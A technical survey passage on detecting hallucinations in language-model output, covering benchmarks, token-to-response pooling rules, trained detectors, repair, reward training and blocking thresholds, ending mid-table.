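HaluText is the text part of the HaluCheck benchmark, which also includes agent trajectories in HaluAgent. For HaluText's main component, HaluReal, Qiu and colleagues had language models alter names and numbers or add invented details in Wikipedia passages and material from question-answering datasets. The tested models receive no source and must rely on what they learned in training, so the task tests factuality rather than faithfulness.

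A model labels the text as containing a hallucination, not containing one, or "uncertain". If it finds a hallucination, it must also quote and correct the hallucinated words. Accuracy gives half a point for "uncertain", as in HaluAgent. The English results below include accuracy recalculated in two ways, first with "uncertain" answers counted as wrong and then with them excluded.

| Model | Accuracy | Uncertain | Accuracy if uncertain is wrong | Accuracy without uncertain answers | Span F1 |
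|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 76.6% | 91.8% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 67.9% | 74.2% | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 63.5% | 75.3% | 0.429 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 37.5% | 84.4% | 0.426 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8% | 1.6% | 54.0% | 54.9% | 0.237 |

These six models rank in the same order on accuracy and span F1, unlike in SHAM-Bench. But the accuracy ranking depends on giving uncertain answers half credit. Gemini 3 Flash would overtake Gemini 3.1 Pro if those answers counted as wrong, and GPT-5-mini would move up to second place if they were left out.

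The span score gives no such credit. An uncertain answer quotes no words, so every hallucinated span in that text counts as missed. This probably helps explain why GPT-5-mini's span F1 is only 0.426 even though the model was right 84% of the time when it gave a definite answer. Accuracy and span F1 therefore differ in how they score uncertain answers, as well as in what the model has to find.

This span F1 differs from RAGTruth's in how it matches spans. Qiu and colleagues use another language model, Qwen3.5, to judge whether a predicted span refers to the same error as an annotated one, and they count each match once regardless of length. A prediction slightly longer than the annotated span can therefore receive full credit, whereas character scoring would penalize the extra text. Replacing Qwen3.5 with a rule that accepts any overlap between spans raised the average span F1 from 0.368 to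 0.444, while replacing it with a different language model lowered the scores. The ranking of the evaluated models was nearly the same with all three methods, so comparisons within the benchmark are more reliable than the absolute scores.

HaluText also has a smaller component, HaluFake, made up of descriptions of invented people, places and events. Qiu and colleagues score it only on whole texts, again with half credit for "uncertain". On the English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 53.4%, but it answered "uncertain" 93.2% of the time and "hallucinated" the other 6.8%, so it never labeled an invented description as true. Gemini 3 Flash had a recall of 93.9% because it called most of them hallucinated. For a chatbot that could look up uncertain claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro might be just as useful despite its lower recall.

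The errors in HaluReal are planted, but the results seem to carry over to natural ones. When Qiu and colleagues tested the same 14 models on 400 texts with naturally occurring hallucinations, the models' English accuracy scores on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.95.

### Applying the results to dialogue

RAGTruth, SHAM-Bench and HaluText consist of single answers, summaries, translations and descriptions, with no multi-turn dialogue. They don't test whether a detector can use an earlier turn as evidence, recognize a contradiction between two replies or ignore harmless small talk.

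RAGTruth's question answering task, in which a model answers one question from retrieved passages, is the closest match to dialogue. A detector that works there might also work on a chatbot's reply to a single factual question. But those answers average about 130 words, while the Dahl reply has 13, and opinions and personal remarks are much more common in conversation. Trained detectors did poorly on other kinds of document-based text, so there is little reason to expect their scores or thresholds to hold for dialogue.

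Base rates, vague boundaries and replies without hallucinations should affect scores in dialogue too, because their effects follow from the formulas rather than the type of text. The size of these effects will depend on reply length and how often the chatbot hallucinates.

Vukovic and colleagues applied one method to both settings. They had a language model turn the source into a database and check the text against it, first on RAGTruth and then on 210 task-oriented conversations from DiaHalu. For the conversations, they built the database from the dialogue itself. The method gives a verdict and an explanation instead of labelling tokens, so the results don't show whether span detection transfers as well. Running LettuceDetect on the 500 GPT-2 replies with human-marked spans from *Neural Path Hunter* would test this more directly, but the knowledge triples would need to be rewritten as text.

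## Turning token scores into a verdict on a response

A token-level detector can also judge whole responses by combining its token scores into one number and comparing that number with a threshold. The same detector could then highlight suspect words and flag the response as a whole. The verdict depends heavily on the formula that combines the scores, known as a pooling rule.

### Four pooling rules

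Suppose the $T$ tokens of a response have scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$ between 0 and 1. Four common rules turn them into a response score $S$:

- Maximum: $S = \max_i s_i$. Applying a threshold to this score gives the same verdict as flagging tokens at that threshold and then using the any-token rule.
- Mean: $S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i s_i$.
- Top-$k$ mean: the average of the $k$ highest scores, where $k$ is either a fixed number or a share of the length.
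- Noisy-or: $S = 1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i)$. If the scores are accurate probabilities and the tokens are independent, this is the probability that at least one token is hallucinated.

Suppose a system replies "Yes he did. He also wrote Dracula", and a detector gives "Dracula" a score of 0.9 and the other six words 0.02 each. In a clean reply of the same length, every word scores 0.02. The longer replies in the table add 63 words that also score 0.02 each.

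| Rule | 7 words, one error | 7 words, clean | 70 words, one error | 70 words, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mean of the top two | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Mean of the top tenth, $k = \lfloor 0.1T \rfloor + 1$ | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Noisy-or | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The maximum stays high at either length, while the mean falls as the high score is averaged over more words. A seven-word reply with no hallucination but one mildly suspicious word, scored 0.15, would have a mean of 0.04 and so rank as more likely to be hallucinated than the long reply that names the wrong book.

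Noisy-or has the opposite problem, because many low scores combine into a high one. At 0.02 per word, every clean reply longer than 34 words would score above 0.5. Noisy-or also assumes that errors in different words are independent, which is unrealistic. If the three words of a title each score 0.5, they are probably all correct or all wrong, so the chance of an error is close to 0.5, but noisy-or gives 0.88.

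The maximum seems unaffected by length here only because every clean word has the same score. Real scores vary, so a longer reply is more likely to contain a high one, and false alarms become more likely with length, as they do under the any-token rule. A top-$k$ mean is a compromise because it gives less weight to an isolated false spike but also to a real one-word error.

Mean pooling is still in use. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) score each token by how far the model seems to rely on its own knowledge instead of the retrieved documents, then average the scores. They report an AUROC above 0.9 on HalluRAG. HalluRAG's answers are about a quarter as long as those in RAGTruth's question answering, so the token scores for each error are averaged with fewer others.

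### The first token of a hallucinated span

The maximum works well only if at least one token in each error stands out. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested which tokens do. They recomputed the next-token probabilities for RAGTruth responses from four open models. They grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position within the hallucinated span and measured how well simple signals separated each group from the tokens that annotators had not marked. One signal was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

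With entropy or perplexity, the AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated span. For later tokens, it was only slightly above 0.5 with every signal tested. The median span had six to eight tokens, so the signals were weak for most of the hallucinated text.

The Dahl reply suggests why. After "He also wrote", the model has many titles to choose from. Once it has generated "The Time", "Machine" is almost certain, although it is just as unsupported.

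Because the first token of a hallucinated span carries most of the signal, this pattern favours taking the maximum token score over the mean. The mean dilutes that signal with later tokens that carry almost none. A detector can also judge whole responses well but mark spans poorly. If every hallucinated span were seven tokens long and a detector flagged only the first token of each, it would judge every response correctly but have a token-level F1 of 0.25.

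An AUROC of 0.8 still leaves many errors, and the first-token signal varied a lot between responses. Snel and Oh also compared the first tokens of hallucinations with clean tokens in general, not with the first tokens of correct names. A model may be just as uncertain before a correct title, and using the maximum token score would then raise false alarms.

The finding applies more to raw uncertainty signals than to trained detectors. If hallucinated spans were seven tokens long, a detector that ranked the first token of each span perfectly and the later ones at random would have a token AUROC of about 0.57. CORTEX, the trained detector by Furumai and colleagues, has an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on RAGTruth's question answering, so it must also detect most of the later tokens.

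### Small detectors trained on critics' marks

Min and colleagues trained their token-level detectors, called TokenHD, without human span labels. They asked four language models, the critics, to copy out the wrong parts of math solutions by GPT-4o-mini. Only 64% of the copied passages matched the solution exactly, so another model restored the original wording, which raised the share to 98%. Each token's label is a weighted average of the critics' marks. Min and colleagues chose the weights to match reference labels as closely as possible, and o4-mini received the largest, about 0.6. They then trained detectors with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on about 49,000 solutions.

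GPT-5 and o3 labelled the test solutions. These are the results for Math-500:

| Detector | Token F1 on hallucinated solutions (0 to 100) | Tokens correctly left unflagged in clean solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 9.9 | 98.9% |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8% |
| TokenHD-8B | 64.6 | 98.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 55.1 | 99.8% |
| o4-mini, prompted | 71.4 | 99.9% |

TokenHD-0.6B, the smallest TokenHD detector, locates errors better than QwQ-32B, a model more than 50 times its size, but it wrongly flags more than 20 times as many tokens in clean solutions. It produces about ten false flags per 200 clean tokens, so the maximum rule would probably flag most clean solutions. The detector may therefore be useful for finding an error in a solution already known to be wrong, but unsuitable for deciding which solutions are wrong.

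Enlarging the detector from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised F1 by only 0.9 points but removed three quarters of the false flags. The larger model's advantage would probably be clearer on response verdicts than on spans. The training data may explain some of the false flags, since most of its solutions contained errors and Min and colleagues added only a small set of clean ones.

The main tests are mathematical, and none is a conversation. A capable model can often find a wrong calculation or an invalid step from the problem alone, but a detector for dialogue has to compare the reply with supplied facts and earlier turns. TokenHD-8B did about as well on science and finance questions as on mathematics (F1 of 64 to 66), but scored only 49 and 41 on two code benchmarks. Adding code to the training data raised those scores to 74 and 70. TokenHD-8B's F1 on Math-500 also fell to 41 when Gemini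 2.0 Flash wrote the solutions, so a change in the model writing the responses can affect detection even within the same subject.

### Experiments that compare pooling rules

Min and colleagues also used TokenHD-8B to choose among ten new solutions to problems that GPT-4o-mini had answered wrongly. They pooled the token scores of each solution and picked the one with the lowest result. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 236 cases:

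| How the solution was chosen | Correct | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, without TokenHD | 25.8% | 61 |
| Lowest mean score | 31.8% | 75 |
| Lowest mean of the worst 10% of tokens | 34.3% | 81 |
| Lowest minimum score | 35.2% | 83 |
| Upper limit (at least one of the ten is correct) | 56.4% | 133 |

Using only the worst tokens beat the full mean by six cases, which is too few to show that it is the better method. It is surprising that the minimum did best, because it depends on the token the detector considers safest and ignores the likely errors. Min and colleagues did not include the maximum in this comparison.

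*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) pools a small network's internal features instead of per-token scores. For each token, the network takes the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens, then averages its features over the 15% of positions where they are strongest. Classifiers given only summary statistics for each response had a macro F1 of at most 0.43, compared with 0.67 for the network, so these statistics leave out a lot of useful information. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so the network wasn't simply detecting long responses.

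How a scoring rule averages word confidences can matter as much as the choice of rule. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) scores a response by its least confident pair of adjacent words. If one word has a confidence of 0.001 and the other 0.9, their arithmetic mean is 0.45, but their geometric mean is 0.03. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowered AUROC on RAGTruth by about 20 points. The geometric mean lets one improbable word determine the verdict, even though such a word is often unusual wording and not a hallucination.

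Averaging the scores of the few worst tokens seems a reasonable starting point, particularly when the scores are noisy. There is too little evidence to show that this works better than taking the maximum, or to recommend a particular share of tokens, so developers should compare several rules on replies from their own system.

### One detector at both levels

CORTEX is the most direct test of whether one token-level detector can serve both token-level and response-level detection. It runs an open model on each answer twice, with and without the retrieved documents, and subtracts one internal representation of each token from the other. Furumai and colleagues expect a consistent change when the documents support the token, and a weaker one when they don't. A second feature subtracts the influence that reached the token through earlier words in the answer, because a later word may rely on a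 fact already stated there. A small classifier trained on token labels turns these features into token scores, and the highest score becomes the verdict on the answer.

The table gives average precision on a scale of 0 to 1, with the best of five other detectors for comparison:

| Dataset and open model | Tokens: CORTEX | Tokens: best other | Answers: CORTEX | Answers: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
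| RAGTruth, Llama | 0.569 | 0.427 | 0.689 | 0.733 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen | 0.594 | 0.458 | 0.760 | 0.668 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral | 0.547 | 0.424 | 0.679 | 0.678 |
| HalluRAG, Llama | 0.769 | 0.688 | 0.780 | 0.799 |
| HalluRAG, Qwen | 0.750 | 0.658 | 0.791 | 0.787 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral | 0.731 | 0.619 | 0.801 | 0.801 |

CORTEX leads on tokens in every row. On answers, it is clearly ahead in one row, behind in two and about level in the other three. That is still a good result, because CORTEX was trained without answer labels, while the other detectors were built to score answers. The token columns may overstate CORTEX's advantage, because Furumai and colleagues had to adapt the other detectors to score tokens.

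CORTEX smooths its token scores differently for the two tasks. The smoothing step assumes that each token shares its neighbour's true label with a fixed probability, which Furumai and colleagues set to 0.993 for marking tokens and 0.930 for judging answers. Suppose one token scores 0.99 and all the tokens around it score 0.02. Smoothing lowers the high score to about 0.37 at the answer setting and to 0.005 at the token setting. A run of three tokens at 0.99 stays above 0.9 under both. Strong smoothing therefore produces tidy spans but can erase a one-token error, and the answer may then go unflagged because it is judged by its highest token score. Smoothing the same raw scores twice takes little computation, so one detector can still serve both tasks.

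### Copying sentence labels onto tokens

For the HalluRAG token scores, Furumai and colleagues converted labels in the other direction, from sentences to tokens, by copying GPT-4o's label for each sentence onto every token in it. This does not change the answer's label, but it counts the correct words in a hallucinated sentence as errors.

In the Dahl reply, a detector that marked exactly the two titles would have perfect precision against the copied labels but a recall of 0.6, because four other words in the sentence are also labeled hallucinated. Its F1 would be 0.75, while a detector that marked the whole sentence would score 1. Copied labels also affect training, because they mark ordinary words such as "also" and "wrote" as hallucinated in some sentences and clean in others.

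Copying labels also raises the base rate, and with it the average precision a detector would get by chance. The weakest detector in the comparison was close to chance on tokens in both datasets, but its average precision was about 0.27 on HalluRAG and 0.05 on RAGTruth. CORTEX's higher token scores on HalluRAG are therefore not evidence that it locates errors better there.

Any method that spreads high scores over a sentence may also have an advantage when labels cover whole sentences. After Furumai and colleagues applied their smoothing step to another detector, RAGLens, that detector overtook CORTEX on HalluRAG tokens with two of the three open models. CORTEX kept its lead on RAGTruth, where people had marked the spans.

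Min and colleagues made a similar conversion with process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, by giving every token the score of its step. On Math-500, a reward model with 72 billion parameters had a token F1 of 34.6, compared with 64.6 for TokenHD-8B. Some of this gap is unavoidable because even a perfect step-level detector would mark the correct text in any step that contains an error.

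### Learning token scores from response labels

Researchers can also train a token scorer without labels for individual tokens. Multiple-instance learning treats a response as a bag of tokens with one label for the whole bag. Under the any-token rule, the response is labeled as hallucinated if at least one of its tokens is hallucinated.

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, use this approach in a detector called HaMI. It scores each token from the language model's hidden state, the vector of numbers that the model computes at that position. HaMI then averages the top tenth of the scores, using the formula for $k$ in the first table. If $\bar{s}^{+}$ is this average for a hallucinated response and $\bar{s}^{-}$ the average for a clean one, training minimizes

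$$1 - \bar{s}^{+} + \bar{s}^{-},$$

plus a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring tokens. This pushes the highest scores up in hallucinated responses and down in clean ones.

Niu, Haddadi and Pang tested HaMI on four question-answering datasets with three language models. Its basic version had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88 on whole answers. It beat SAPLMA, an earlier detector that uses only the last token, in all 12 combinations, though usually by less than 0.03. In a separate comparison on four of these combinations, choosing tokens adaptively raised AUROC by 0.007 to 0.030 over using the last token. The answers there averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the "top tenth" was usually two tokens. These results are therefore weak evidence about long replies, where finding the right tokens should matter more.

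Accurate response verdicts also don't guarantee that the token scores mark the right words. The training objective only requires a few tokens in a hallucinated response to score highly, and the penalty for abrupt changes only partly encourages the detector to mark the rest of the span. Niu, Haddadi and Pang note that the selected tokens may be near the wrong answer rather than inside it. The scores therefore need testing against human span labels before they are shown to users as highlights.

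Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, give up token scores to get a better verdict. Their detector computes many features for each token, keeps the highest value of each feature across the response, and computes a single score from those values. The values can come from different tokens, so the detector can combine several clues, but it produces no token scores to use for highlighting. Das and colleagues' earlier utterance-level detector works in much the same way.

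On short answers, this detector was competitive with the full version of HaMI, which also compares repeated samples of each answer. On long answers, it beat HaMI and matched or beat mean pooling. Fujikawa and Sato attribute the advantage over the mean to the gradient, the signal that adjusts a detector during training. In the simplest case, if each feature is active on one token in ten, the squared size of the gradient is at least 100 times larger with the maximum than with the mean. Averaging therefore weakens the training signal as well as the final score. Their detector added a median of 0.5% to response time, while full HaMI took 7 to 34 times as long.

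### Detection during generation

Token scores are available before the reply is finished, so a program can act on them during generation. The maximum suits this use because it never falls as more tokens arrive. Once a token's score passes the threshold, the reply stays flagged, whereas a running mean can drop back below the threshold later in the reply.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, uses probes, small classifiers that read the hidden state at each token as the model writes. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, labelled the names, dates and citations in long answers to provide the training data. An error may occupy only part of a labelled entity, as when only the final "02" in "born in 2002" is wrong, so the clearest signal may not come from the first token. Training therefore starts with a loss on every token and gradually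 shifts to one on the highest score in each entity. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the token-level approach but replaces the linear probe with a small neural network.

On long factual answers, the simplest probes separated hallucinated from supported entities with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.87, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for entropy. Obeso and colleagues also tested the probes on complete mathematical solutions, using each solution's highest token score as the verdict. The AUROC was 0.85 to 0.86, even though the probes were trained only on factual answers. Pooling token scores can therefore work on errors outside the training data, at least when one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong.

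Using token scores to make a model abstain is harder. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Obeso and colleagues made it abstain whenever any token's score passed a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose, but thresholds strict enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. The probes also target invented entities, so they may miss a false relation between two real ones, such as the wrong author for an existing book.

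A running maximum also works poorly for long reasoning, because it stays high even if the model corrects an early mistake. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination as a state that can change as the reasoning continues, and combines judgements of individual steps into a signal about everything written so far.

### A detector built for whole responses

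Some detectors use evidence that no token in the reply contains. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, continue the conversation after the reply and look for instability. They prompt the model with follow-up questions until there are 20 answers, including the original. SAPLMA then gives each answer one score, $S_k$, and their measure, SpikeScore, is the sharpest bend in the sequence:

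$$\max_k \left| S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1} \right|.$$

Scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 in successive turns give a value of 1.2, while scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give zero because they rise by the same amount each time. Deng and colleagues expect a model that began with a hallucination to contradict itself more sharply when questioned.

SAPLMA was trained on one of six datasets and tested on a mixture of the other five, with each dataset used for training in turn. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average SpikeScore was more than twice as high after hallucinated answers as after factual ones in all six tests. The scores also varied more after hallucinated answers, so an individual hallucination may not stand out even when the average is high.

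SpikeScore is designed to transfer between subjects, which trained detectors often do poorly. But it needs 19 extra answers for each verdict, and a spike in a later turn does not show which words in the first reply are wrong. A system that also has to highlight errors would need a separate token-level detector.

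## What happens when each kind of detector is put to use

A program can act on a detector's output by repairing the reply, blocking it or warning the user. Developers can also use the output to train the chatbot. Replacing a wrong title requires knowing which words to replace, which a token-level detector can show, while blocking a reply requires only an utterance-level detector's yes or no. Benchmark scores don't fully predict the results, which also depend on the rest of the system and how people respond to warnings.

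### Repairing a reply

The critic that Dziri and colleagues trained on planted errors is one half of Neural Path Hunter. The other half replaces the names that the critic flags:

1. The program blanks out the flagged names. The Dahl reply becomes "He also wrote ___ and ___".
2. A language model reads the conversation, the triples and the remaining words, and produces a vector for each blank that represents what would fit there.
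3. A second language model turns each vector into a query. It works through the blanks in order and takes the previous replacement into account.
4. The program compares the query with the triples around the conversation's main entity and fills the blank from the best match.

The repaired reply names The BFG and Charlie and the Chocolate Factory, both of which Dahl wrote.

Dziri and colleagues took 200 replies that the critic had flagged from each of three dialogue systems. Three people judged each reply before and after the repair.

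| System | Hallucinated, before | Hallucinated, after | Fluent, before | Fluent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97.5% | 56.5% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| AdapterBot | 95.5% | 59.0% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT2-KE | 97.0% | 58.5% | 91.5% | 86.0% |

The repair fixed about 40% of the flagged replies, with a small loss of fluency. The critic flagged 19% of GPT-2's replies, so the repair would fix about 8% of all its replies. Hallucinations that the critic misses remain in the replies.

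The first column also shows that the critic was right about 97.5% of the GPT-2 replies it flagged, which is its precision as an utterance-level detector. Its precision in marking the hallucinated spans was lower, about 83%, on a different sample of GPT-2 replies. If the critic marks the wrong name in a hallucinated reply, the reply is still correctly flagged, but the repair stage replaces a correct name and leaves the error in place.

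The retriever causes failures too. When the program blanked out the names in human replies, the retriever's first choice was the original name 73% of the time. If its choices were independent, it would recover both names in a two-name reply only about half the time. A mismatch isn't always an error, though, because another of Dahl's books might also fit the reply.

Dziri and colleagues also tried the repair without the critic, blanking out every name. They scored the results with FeQA, which automatically checks whether questions about a reply have the same answers in the source.

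| FeQA score | GPT-2 | AdapterBot | GPT2-KE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 26.5 | 23.1 | 19.5 |
| Repair of flagged names | 29.0 | 27.2 | 26.2 |
| Repair of every name | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.9 |

Replacing every name made the replies less faithful, because the retriever sometimes replaced a correct name with a wrong one. This is good evidence that repair by substitution requires locating the errors first. It is weaker evidence against utterance-level detection, since a system that only labels whole replies could leave the clean ones alone and have the model rewrite the rest. Dziri and colleagues did not test this.

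A repair system also needs an option for when it has no correct replacement. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a model learns either to correct a hallucinated name or to retract it by telling the user which detail is doubtful. Retraction is easier because the model does not have to know the right answer. During training, the researchers kept corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40 and used probes on the model's internal state to reward successful ones. The method reduced hallucinations by 58% with best-of-32 sampling, which generates 32 candidates and keeps the one that scores best. That reduction is larger than Neural Path Hunter's, but the two systems started from different models and errors, and generating 32 candidates takes far more computation.

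Token-level detection is clearly the right kind for editing, although both of these systems work on names. Retrieving a name can't repair an unsupported description such as "a critically acclaimed thriller", and when a reply omits something, there is nothing to blank out. Rewriting the whole reply may work better for those errors.

### Training a model with the detector's output

In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. A hallucination detector can supply the reward. Wu and colleagues (2023) had people mark errors in individual parts of an answer, and trained a model with separate rewards for those parts instead of one preference between whole answers. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards at both levels, using a language model instead of people to check the claims.

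Their pilot study on financial questions shows why the level might matter. On average, only 2.8% of the tokens in a response were hallucinated, but when the model answered each question eight times, 95% of the sets of eight included at least one hallucinated response. A single reward per response applies to every token, so penalizing a response for one wrong figure can also make the correct figures around it less likely.

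BALTO gives each token its own reward, which Li and colleagues call an advantage. If a response has $N^-$ hallucinated tokens and $N^+$ supported ones, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } t \text{ is hallucinated,} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if } t \text{ belongs to a supported claim,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a response has four hallucinated tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets 0.1, so the rewards and penalties sum to zero. This balance matters because penalties alone can teach a model to say less, and a fixed bonus for every supported token can teach it to pad its answers with safe facts. To avoid encouraging padding, a response with no hallucinations gets no bonus.

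The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The score is the share of responses without hallucinations multiplied by a measure of how much information they keep relative to the untrained model's responses. ConFiQA tests whether a model follows evidence that conflicts with what it learned earlier, and FinLLM-Eval contains the financial questions.

| Reward | Level | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
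|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 68.2 | 40.4 | 34.6 |
| Hallucinated or not | response | 86.8 | 49.9 | 35.3 |
| Share of claims that are correct | response | 90.0 | 67.9 | 46.9 |
| Penalty for hallucinated tokens only | token | 84.2 | 55.0 | 28.2 |
| Penalty, with a fixed bonus of 1 for supported tokens | token | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.4 |
| BALTO | token | 93.8 | 70.0 | 53.6 |

BALTO scores highest on all three datasets, but token-level rewards are not better in general. Penalizing only the hallucinated tokens did worse on every dataset than rewarding the share of correct claims, and on two of them it did worse than a yes-or-no verdict.

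On RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval, most of the improvement over a yes-or-no reward came from using the share of correct claims as the reward, not from moving to token-level rewards. This share is one number per response, but a detector has to check every claim to calculate it. An ordinary utterance-level detector only decides whether a response is hallucinated, so it could not provide that number.

Marking errors precisely also helped. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a response wrongly states that revenue fell by 11.4%, and BALTO penalizes only the percentage. When they penalized whole claims instead, the score on FinLLM-Eval dropped from 53.6 to 38.6.

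Errors in the labels also lowered the score. Leaving 20% of the hallucinated tokens unmarked reduced it to 48.7, and marking 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated reduced it to 33.2. Li and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. The comparison is uneven, because supported tokens are much more common than hallucinated ones, so mislabeling 20% of them produces far more wrong labels. Still, a detector that often flags supported text would be a poor source of token-level rewards.

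The results for the 4-billion-parameter model are less encouraging. On RAGTruth, BALTO raised the share of responses without hallucinations from 62% to 94%, but the responses kept only 57% of the information. The combined score fell from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval. Training with any of the other rewards that Li and colleagues tried also left this model below its untrained score on both datasets. BALTO did better than those alternatives, but it's debatable whether the training improved the model.

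Most of these scores depend on an automatic judge of faithfulness, which can make mistakes. People checked 90 examples and found that about one in five of the verifier's hallucination verdicts was wrong. Accuracy on ConFiQA is a more independent measure because a program compares the answers with reference answers. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 80.2% correctly with BALTO and 74.4% with the share-of-claims reward.

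*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for the simpler approach of rewarding whole responses. Training follows a gradient, which indicates how to change the model to earn more reward. According to the paper's main theorem, if a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, possibly with later ones given less weight, the response reward alone gives an unbiased estimate of that gradient. A developer could then train the model without knowing the token rewards.

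However, an unbiased estimate is only right on average, and it can still vary a lot from one sample to the next. Li and colleagues' argument concerns this variance. Under their assumptions, BALTO's gradient has a lower variance than the response-level one whenever

$$4\,\mathbb{E}\big[(N^-)^2\big] < T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the response in tokens and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over responses. If exactly 2.8% of each response were hallucinated, the condition would hold only for responses of up to about 320 tokens. Lower variance does not guarantee faster learning either, because BALTO's updates are also much smaller, and shrinking every update reduces its variance without adding any information.

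The two results are compatible. Response-level rewards can reduce a model's hallucinations, as the table shows, and token-level rewards may do so with fewer samples if the credit is balanced. Token-level training is promising, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one set of experiments, which used small models and single answers rather than conversations.

### Blocking or escalating a reply

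An utterance-level score is enough for a system that either sends or withholds a whole reply. Amazon Bedrock's contextual grounding check, introduced in 2024, gives a response one score for its grounding in the source and another for its relevance to the question, and blocks the response if either score falls below the developer's threshold. Microsoft's groundedness detection for Azure, also from 2024, returns an overall verdict and the ungrounded passages, so a developer can block the reply or edit it.

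*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of spans, criticizes whole-response scores for forcing an all-or-nothing choice. This is a drawback for a long answer with one wrong date, but it matters less for a short reply such as the Dahl one, which would be of little use without the two titles.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $c_m$ be the cost of sending a hallucinated reply and $c_b$ the cost of blocking a good one, and suppose that blocking a hallucinated reply costs nothing. If the detector gives an accurate probability $p$ that a reply is hallucinated, the system should block the reply when

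$$p > \frac{c_b}{c_b + c_m}.$$

Suppose that a shop's chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 50 are hallucinated. Blocking a good reply costs $2, because a member of staff has to answer instead. A missed error costs $20 if the chatbot gives wrong information about refunds, but only $5 if it gets a product's history wrong. The developer can run the same detector at three settings:

- Lenient: it flags 60% of hallucinated replies and 2% of good ones.
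- Strict: it flags 90% and 10%.
- Very strict: it flags 98% and 40%.

| Setting | Errors missed | Good replies blocked | F1 | Total cost at $20 per missed error | Total cost at $5 per missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 50 | 0 | 0 | $1,000 | $250 |
| Lenient | 20 | 19 | 0.61 | $438 | $138 |
| Strict | 5 | 95 | 0.47 | $290 | $215 |
| Very strict | 1 | 380 | 0.20 | $780 | $765 |
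| Block everything | 0 | 950 | 0.10 | $1,900 | $1,900 |

The strict setting is cheapest for refunds, even though its F1 is lower than the lenient setting's. A developer who chose the setting with the best F1 would pay $148 too much on refunds. For product history, the lenient setting is cheapest, and the very strict one costs three times as much as having no detector. Strict becomes cheaper than lenient once a missed error costs more than about $10.

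The base rate affects the decision just as much. Obeso and colleagues' probes blocked about half of the correct answers on short factual questions, but more than 70% of the model's attempted answers were wrong. At the refund costs, blocking half of the roughly 30 correct answers in every 100 would cost $30, and catching two errors would save more than that. In the shop, blocking half of the 950 good replies would cost $950, nearly as much as all 50 errors would.

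Token-level detection can improve decisions about which replies to block if it identifies what the error is about. A system could block a reply with a doubtful refund period but send one with a doubtful founding date. An utterance-level detector could do the same only if it also estimated how serious the error was. For a plain decision to send or block, though, utterance-level detection is the natural choice, and a token-level detector is worth using only if it classifies whole replies more accurately.

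### Showing the user a warning

A chatbot can also leave the decision to the user, by highlighting doubtful words or putting a warning on the whole answer. Experiments so far have found little evidence that highlighting leads to better decisions, although it seems more helpful because it shows users what to check.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) made the most direct comparison in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice, a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, a third saw it with the less probable words highlighted, and a fourth saw advice that only implied the answer.

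The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice:

| | Plain advice | Reminder on the whole answer | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
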